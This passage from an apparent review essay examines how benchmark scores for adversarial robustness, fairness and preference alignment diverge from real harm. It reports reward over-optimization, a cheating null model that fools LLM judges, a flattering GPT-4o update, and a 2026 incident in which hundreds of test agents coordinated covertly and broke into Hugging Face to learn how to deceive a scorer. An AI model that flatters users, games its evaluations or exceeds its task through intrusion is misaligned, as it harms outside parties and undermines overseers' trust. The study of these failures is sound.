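In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues doubted that the leaderboard is very informative about practical systems. They trained a simple detector to look for unusual patterns in an image's spatial frequencies, and counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the network and escaped the detector.

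On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' undefended network every time, but a version of the detector that used only the images detected every attempt. Two older attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the network, went undetected 53% and 43% of the time. AutoAttack was also easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet pictures, 11% of attempts went undetected at 32 × 32 pixels and about 4% at 64 × 64. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the benchmark uses unrealistically strong attacks and that results on tiny pictures may not apply to larger ones.

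The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that attackers who know about a detector can often evade it. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to find out whether a harmful change exists within the limit, so it doesn't matter whether the change is conspicuous. Lorenz and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, so their results provide little evidence on whether the ranking of robust models would differ on larger images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of ways to train image classifiers, repeated its robustness tests with AutoAttack and with a milder procedure. The conclusions were the same for nearly all the training methods and network designs it considered.

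A more informative test compares robust models with people on larger images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs. They used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers in a pair confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and golden retriever. They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

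Participants mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the others predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers did so between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' low figures reflect the design, which guarantees an average of 50% because whichever label a person picks, one of the two classifiers must have given the same one. Surprisingly, the most robust classifier matched people's answers hardly more often than the least robust, although robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% across the four.

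Reznik and colleagues avoided the built-in 50% by showing the same pictures to 17 other models from RobustBench that had not been used to create them. The models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are strange by design, so these figures don't show how often such disagreements occur in ordinary photographs. Still, they are evidence against the wave's early hope that a model that resists tiny changes learns to see roughly as people do.

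### Seven years of fairness methods against the first one

Fairness researchers had no attacker to show that a method didn't work. A method's weakness could go unnoticed for years because its creators had compared it with a poorly chosen baseline. The obvious baseline was the 2016 method by Hardt, Price and Srebro, usually called postprocessing, which sets a different cutoff for each group. Researchers claimed to improve on it in hundreds of later papers.

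Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two reasons why such comparisons had been misleading. Researchers usually applied the 2016 method to close the gap in error rates completely, while newer methods left some of it open, which normally makes a method look more accurate. Researchers also built the competing methods on different underlying models, so a newer method could look better because its underlying model was better.

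Suppose the 2016 method gives 78% accuracy with no gap, and a newer one gives 79% with a gap of three percentage points. Neither is clearly better. Cruz and Hardt would first reset the newer model's cutoffs purely for accuracy, a step they call "unprocessing", to see how good the underlying model was. Then they would apply the 2016 method to the most accurate model available, this time allowing a gap of three points. If the result is at least 79% accurate, the newer method is no improvement on the 2016 one.

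They ran this comparison with five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that alter the training itself. They combined these methods with four ordinary types of model and also included the ordinary models on their own, for a total of 20 algorithms. They trained each algorithm with 50 randomly chosen settings on each dataset, so that no method lost for lack of tuning. In total, they trained 11,000 models on six datasets, the largest of which covered 2.3 million people.

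Cruz and Hardt picked the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and then adjusted its cutoffs for each permitted gap between groups. The result matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness. Methods that altered the data did worst. One of the better methods, which retrains a model repeatedly under a fairness constraint, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

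Hardt helped invent the winning method, which is a reason for caution, but Cruz had helped develop one of the losing methods, and the two published their code. They could test only methods with usable software and used only tables of data, so the results may differ for images and text. Postprocessing also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so a lender not allowed to use that information may need one of the losing methods.

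Cruz and Hardt thought this should surprise no one, because the 2016 paper already contained a theorem showing that postprocessing is close to optimal if the underlying model predicts nearly as well as the data allow. They also cited similar results for recommendation systems and image generation, where elaborate new methods failed to beat well-tuned old ones. Neglecting baselines is a general weakness of machine learning, and the fairness wave seems to have inherited it along with the benchmark.

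Two papers from 2021 questioned the datasets instead of the methods. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues reconstructed the Adult dataset from the original census records so they could vary its $50,000 income threshold. In 1994 that threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. A model could therefore score well by predicting that almost nobody in those groups earned more. When the researchers changed the threshold, the apparent benefit of fairness methods changed too.

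"Retiring Adult" introduced replacements for the UCI Adult dataset, built from recent census surveys, which Cruz and Hardt later used. In tests on the new data, a model trained to be fair in one American state was often less fair in another, by an amount that was hard to predict. Earlier tests could not reveal this because they used a single table from a single year.

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), written by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, raised a more basic objection to the COMPAS data, which better data collection would not solve. The data's racial categories and criminal histories, like its arrests, are products of earlier decisions by police and courts. Bao and colleagues argued that equal error rates on such data could not support claims about fairness in the justice system, and that researchers should not treat the dataset as a generic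 benchmark.

This was mainly an argument about what the data mean, and it included no experiment that a defender could repeat. But it applies even when the results are flawless. Cruz and Hardt could show which method best equalizes error rates, but they wrote that they had nothing new to say about whether anyone should equalize them.

### When a preference score and quality come apart

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly against a reward model. Doing this with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model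 against a small reward model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized language model and the original, a measure of how far training has moved it. When the researchers simply generated n answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the gold score followed

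gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, with a gold score of 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 would bring the gold score down to 0.75, even though the small model would rate the winner higher. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slightly different formula.

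Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise the gold score that training could reach at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. The main limitation is that the gold scores came from a model instead of people. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), so the pattern is unlikely to result from using a model as the judge.

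Published win rates have a related problem: the judge is usually another language model, and such judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They asked AlpacaEval's baseline model, which by definition wins 50% of the time against itself, to be more or less wordy, and its win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate what each win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also brought the leaderboard closer to the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models.

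The length correction handles one known bias, but a determined entrant can find others. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. The answer was designed to confuse the judge, and it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. This was deliberate cheating, but ordinary training also rewards whatever the judge scores highly, and developers may not notice when a model picks up a milder version of the same trick.

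Comparisons of the many variants of direct preference optimization (DPO) resemble the fairness study. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested several in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Two methods, ORPO and ASFT, had skipped the usual first stage of training on good example answers and lacked a setting for how strongly preferences should count. Adding both raised their AlpacaEval scores by 3.46 and 8.27 points respectively, and they caught up with DPO. Results depended most on whether a method compared two answers or scored them one at a time, and less on the particular formula, which was the novelty in many papers.

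In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied the data as well. Better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement-learning method, improved results by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use. If that holds widely, academic researchers put much of their effort into the part of the procedure that made the least difference. Trying a new formula takes few resources, whereas collecting good comparisons requires people to judge thousands of answers.

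### Whether safety scores measure general ability

A score can also rise because models are improving in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which explained about three-quarters of the variation between models. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A high correlation means that developers could raise the safety result by building a more capable model, without any safety research.

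Scores on tests of how well a model answers people's requests, such as Chatbot Arena, correlated strongly with capability, but scores on most tests of social bias did not. Among robustness tests, scores on fixed collections of tricky examples tended to correlate with capability, while resistance to attacks computed against each model generally did not.

A company could hardly pass off a general improvement in image recognition as progress on RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores image classifiers on attacked pictures. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones, and better accuracy on unaltered pictures would not help it resist attacks. *VanillaBench* found that robust models generally do worse on unaltered pictures than even ordinary networks of the same design. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the score on attacked pictures with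 more computing and data, but only in combination with adversarial training.

A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A more capable model may really give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters when somebody claims credit for safety work or decides where to spend research money. The strength of the correlation also depends on the models in the sample. If most developers give their most capable models the most safety training, the two scores will rise together even though one doesn't cause the other. For preference alignment, a simpler explanation is that the training was always partly meant to make models more useful, and the benchmarks reward usefulness.

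### Three ways a score can mislead

These experiments found three kinds of failure, which call for different remedies. In the first, the score is wrong, and the method never had the property its creators thought they had measured. In the second, the score is right but stops improving. In the third, the score is right, and may even improve, but it measures something other than what people were worried about.

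Wrong scores are mostly a problem of the adversarial examples wave. Its definition of success covers every allowed change to an image, so one working attack refutes a claim, and outsiders refuted dozens. Making claims this easy to refute is a strength of the definition, even if the results reflect badly on the papers. Preference alignment has a milder version of the problem in win rates that reward length. To challenge those win rates, a critic has to show that the judge is biased, which is harder to establish than a misclassified image and easier to dispute.

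Scores stalled in both of the older waves, but for different reasons. The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has hardly moved since 2024. There is still much room for improvement, but raising the score now takes very large resources. In fairness research, a method from 2016 could already achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates found in Cruz and Hardt's tests. That method was already near the limit of what the data allowed, so there was little left to gain on that measure and researchers could have stopped looking for improvements sooner.

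Preference alignment is the clearest case of a score that measures something other than what it is meant to. Gao and colleagues found that a reward could rise while the quality it stood for fell, and scores on the popular chat benchmarks largely follow general capability. The COMPAS data have the same defect even without over-optimization, because they record arrests, which are a poor measure of crime. Robust accuracy also has this defect if people take it as a sign that a model sees as they do.

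More careful testing can correct a wrong score, and a new idea may improve one that has stalled, but neither helps when the score measures the wrong thing. To find that out, researchers have to compare the score with other evidence about the harm itself, such as human judgements, court records or what attackers actually do.

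## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioners

Most evidence about harm comes from the organizations that run these systems and from outsiders who test them. One well-documented case can prove that a system with good scores caused harm that its scores had not revealed. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because companies choose what to disclose and investigators look for failures.

### How phishers get past image classifiers

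A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The detector uses several image classifiers to look for features such as copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 it passed 9,174 of these uncertain cases, all imitating the most popular targets, to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about half of them and stopped once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

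The phishers used simple tricks. They altered the company's name in its logo on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". None of these tricks requires computing gradients, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how a given page was made. Their sample also leaves out some of the most relevant cases, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a good adversarial example often makes a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Still, the pages show that people with money at stake attack image classifiers, with changes far larger than the few brightness steps allowed on RobustBench. This supports the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues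 that real attackers seldom need to be subtle.

A classifier is also usually only one part of a product's defences. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than ordinary users do. Only the fourth examines a post's content, and it includes the nudity and hate-speech classifiers that researchers typically attack. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would probably fail at the first layer, and a spammer whose post is blocked usually can't tell which layer caught it.

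Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed contestant 608. But the winners were two professional security researchers who finished on the 42nd day, partly because they had waited to see how others did. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on the 12th day, an approach a criminal would probably prefer.

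Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their tests, while 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth included experiments on a real system. That share is surprisingly low for security conferences, where one would expect the most interest in actual attackers.

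### What companies worried about

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. They asked which attack on a machine-learning system would do the most damage. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples, such as a doctored road sign, though none of the organizations seems to have made cars or drones. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

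Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. Only six of all 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most security engineers also could not detect attacks on models, so organizations that reported none may have missed some. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than other kinds, but its respondents may also have missed attacks. Both studies predate ChatGPT, which gave millions of people access to a model they could attack with typed prompts.

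Researchers can answer that security tests should assume a stronger attacker than those seen so far, because criminals may adopt better methods once crude ones stop working. That is a good reason to study strong attacks, but it isn't evidence that higher robust accuracy has protected anyone yet.

### What product teams needed from fairness research

Fairness researchers usually took a dataset as given and adjusted the model, but product teams often had a different problem. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. The teams' products included chatbots, web search, speech recognition and automated essay scoring.

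Most interviewees thought the data was the best place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said the team had collected more training data, which was the most common remedy. An engineer working on essay scoring had very few high-scoring essays by African American students and wanted to know which schools to collect essays from without paying to have every essay marked. Another team's image captioner kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries, and nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

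Many teams also had no record of people's race or sex. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, are typically not allowed to collect such information about individual pupils. One hiring team built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Without such records, these teams could not have used the 2016 method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

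Several teams had searched the research literature for a suitable metric, often without success. Much of that literature was about who gets a loan, a job or bail, while teams working on search engines or chatbots worried about stereotypes and insults. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." About half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

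Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none. These figures may be optimistic, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press. The study is also several years old, but it is good evidence that many practitioners were stuck at an earlier stage while academics were refining algorithms on the Adult dataset.

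### Error rates before and after a public audit

The engineer's remark about public outcry fits what happened with face-analysis software fairly well. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Each product classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin type.

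Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions by then.

| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

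Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The products' error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively. Nobody had measured these products before, so they are an imperfect control group, but the comparison suggests that being named in public affected companies' error rates.

The audit used a very simple fairness metric and no new algorithm. It worked because it tested products on sale and named the companies responsible. But Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs both times, so some of the improvement may not extend to other pictures. Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from identifying them, so lower error rates on the first don't show that police made fewer false identifications. Even an accurate product can be harmful if the buyer uses it to watch people who have done nothing wrong.

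### A selection-rate ratio in New York's hiring law

New York City went further and made employers publish a metric. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

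The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio instead of a difference. It comes from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for hiring discrimination, so fairness researchers deserve little credit for it. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

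Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of these measures, argues that they cannot reliably detect bias because they ignore the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

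The rules also leave basic matters to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole process in which an employer uses it. Selbst and colleagues had made a similar objection to research that examined risk scores without considering the judges who used them.

Few employers published audit reports or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers' websites. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and the rules give employers considerable discretion over whether a tool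 is covered.

Nearly all the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish them. The published audits cannot show which explanation is correct, and they provide even less evidence on whether the law changed who got hired.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

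On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI.

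OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

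OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's flattery. Scores on its prepared test questions generally looked good. The company also compared a small number of users given the update with users of the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm their impression. It released the update because users had responded well.

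This is reward over-optimization, or something very like it, in a commercial product. Gao and colleagues could detect the problem in their experiment because they had a second, better measure of quality. OpenAI's trial with users lacked such a check because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, and a person who enjoys being agreed with is likely to click thumbs-up in both training and testing.

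OpenAI had already explicitly discouraged flattery in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But it had no test for flattery that could stop a release. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and will block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour even when its metrics are good.

The case shows that a model can do well on preference measures and still treat people badly. OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health but gave no count of people harmed. Because OpenAI reversed the change quickly, the episode provides little evidence about milder flattery, which users might never complain about.

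### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did next. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

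The agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They already knew how to work out the hidden data without exploiting the flaw, but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR found that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway.

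OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests several causes of the incident. In one reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the main model involved, agents cheated in increasingly complex ways, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI had also trained models to work in groups, which may have led agents to communicate when they weren't supposed to. The company ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products.

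OpenAI therefore trained these agents with much more than human preferences, and the incident is not evidence that preference training caused the attack. It does show behavior that preference scores leave out, because a win rate doesn't measure what an agent does over several days with network access, or whether it stays within its instructions when it cannot complete its task. The ExploitGym score didn't reflect the harm either. The attack didn't improve the agents' results because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

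METR's account also has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the investigation cannot be used to estimate how often agents act this way.

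## Publication, co-authorship and funding records

Publication records can show when each wave grew, how large it became, and whether its members co-wrote papers with people who study AI risk. They cover thousands of researchers, but each figure depends on what its compilers chose to count.

### Adversarial examples after the leaderboard stalled

Adversarial examples have the most complete record, because Carlini tried to list every paper on them that appeared on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers usually post their work. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, mentions a 2007 security workshop on the subject and counts more than 150 papers from the previous two years. By late 2019 Carlini was describing his list as "1000+" papers. When he stopped updating it in September 2025, it had 13,697 entries.

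Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation of Carlini's list that updates automatically every week. The Waseda group trained a classifier on Carlini's entries to estimate the probability that each new arXiv paper belongs on the list. In tests on papers not used in training, the classifier ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. By 1 September 2026 the Waseda list had 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month. Carlini's list had grown by at most about 180 a month on average since late 2019.

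The two rates are not strictly comparable. The list includes any paper to which the classifier gives at least a 40% probability of being on topic, so some entries are rated more likely to be off topic than on. One August entry with a score of 71% appears from its title to be about detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Even with a generous allowance for such mistakes, well over a hundred relevant papers are still appearing each month, more than a decade after the founding papers.

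This is surprising because the CIFAR-10 table on the RobustBench leaderboard has no paper dated after 2024. Researchers seem to have lost interest in beating the leaderboard's record but not in the subject, partly because the subject has changed. The August papers still include attacks on traffic-sign and malware detectors, but many others are about jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its rules), instructions hidden in documents that a model reads, or printed signs that can mislead robots.

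A list of this kind counts refuted and sound defences equally. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can break published defences, started from 612,495 arXiv papers. A simple filter reduced these to just over 10,000 that might be about adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might be about defending against them. Its creators also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, equal to about 2% of the possible defence papers. Most of the rest have probably never faced a determined outside test, so the re-evaluations are better evidence about the best-known defences than about the typical one.

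Attacks have also attracted more research than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited in surveys of AI security. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016 and continued to do so, with the widest gap in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but surveys take time to write and so miss recent work. Fujimura's idea of a doable problem may explain the imbalance, because an attack only has to work against the chosen model, while a defence has to withstand attacks not yet devised.

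### Fairness papers and the growth of FAccT

Fairness research has no equivalent of Carlini's list, but several reviews place its growth in the same period. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a slow movement that became a prominent field. *Software Fairness* (2022) reviewed work by software engineers, and 152 of the papers it covered, or 93%, dated from 2017 or later. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023) reviewed 97 studies that uncovered cases of discrimination. The earliest was from 2009, and the numbers rose sharply in 2018 and peaked in 2022, although the data stopped before the end of 2023. Each review covers only part of the field, so together they are better evidence of when the field grew than of its size.

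The longest series comes from the field's conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) collected 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, including 38 extended abstracts. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) found that FAccT grew every year in that period, while numbers at a sister conference, AIES, went up and down. FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026) give recent figures.

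| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The 2026 conference accepted more papers than the first four conferences combined. Part of the latest increase came from a new procedure that let reviewers ask for a revised version instead of rejecting a paper, and 216 of the 325 accepted papers got in this way. Submissions, which are a better measure of interest, rose by 36% in two years.

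The FAccT figures measure the size of a community rather than the number of papers on fairness. Fairness and machine learning dominated the conference in its early years. In 2026 the organizers sorted papers into six areas, none of which is called fairness. The largest was evaluation, with 115 papers, followed by people's experiences of AI systems, with 78. The other four covered law, philosophy, power in institutions, and the building of systems. Many papers that propose a new fairness algorithm go to general machine-learning conferences, so the FAccT figures don't include them. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023, but that label usually covers privacy, transparency and security as well as fairness.

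### The missing count for preference alignment

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on RLHF or DPO. The nearest substitute is a count of all reinforcement-learning papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found about 138 of these at five conferences in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025.

Reinforcement learning also includes work on robots and game-playing programs, and it had been growing every year since 2017, long before ChatGPT. The growth sped up in 2024 and 2025. The paper suggests that research on aligning language models and improving their reasoning caused this. That is plausible, but the paper's totals don't separate alignment research from reasoning research.

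*Paper Espresso* (2026) found a quick turnover in individual methods. In mid-2024 about 25% of the reinforcement-learning papers in its data concerned RLHF. By early 2025 about 65% concerned group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that generates several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Papers on training with rewards that a computer can check also became more common, while RLHF and DPO declined. These are shares of a growing total, so the number of RLHF papers may have fallen less than their share did. GRPO can also use a reward model trained on people's preferences, so some of the shift may have been a change of algorithm rather than of subject.

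With those reservations, the third wave looks different from the others. Fairness had its largest conference ten years after ProPublica's article, and papers on adversarial examples were still plentiful twelve years after the fast gradient sign method, but the best-known methods of preference alignment started to lose ground within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Researchers who had the models, code and computing power for RLHF could use them to train models on mathematics problems instead, and from Fujimura's account one would expect them to do so. Publication counts can't show whether these researchers had ever cared much about making models follow human intentions, because a person who thought the problem was solved would leave the same record as one who had only wanted a publication.

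### Safety papers at three conferences

A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety (work on the most advanced models and on misalignment), ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

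| Year | Share classed as safety | Number classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, while the share of their papers on safety rose about 25-fold. The steepest increase came in 2024, once researchers who took up language models after ChatGPT's release had had time to get papers accepted.

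The early figures seem too low. Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences against adversarial examples from ICLR 2018 alone, yet the classification lists only nine safety papers of any kind across all three conferences in 2019. Research on adversarial examples did not collapse in between, so the language model must have put most of it in another class, probably the one that includes reliability. The table therefore shows the growth of one conception of safety, which was rare in 2019 and familiar by 2024.

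Titles and abstracts are also the easiest parts of a paper to relabel. Some of the 25-fold increase is surely new research, but the classification doesn't show how much.

The project also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. The largest was interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), with 657 papers. The next three were alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with 286. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

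The number of alignment training papers is the closest measure of the third wave in these data, though it leaves out papers whose abstracts present preference training only as a way to make models more useful. On this definition, 45% of the AI safety papers at the main conferences are about alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming, subjects that grew out of two of the waves.

Much less of it concerns severe harm directly. There were 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 34 on scheming and deception, nine on control (limiting the damage from a model that works against its operators), and three on biological risk. These 101 papers are about 4% of the safety total. The project's creators considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that the language model judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

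Conference papers also leave out much risk-focused work, which often appears in reports and blog posts, so a research area can be active even if it is almost absent from conferences. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) had to look beyond arXiv to cover its subject, and included 372 full-length manuscripts from other sources, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, and 582 entries from public wikis.

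The classification put ethics and fairness in a separate class from the start, so a paper on fairness could not count as safety, however useful it was to safety researchers. Fairness is absent from the 17 subdomains because of this rule, so its absence is not evidence that the fairness wave contributed nothing.

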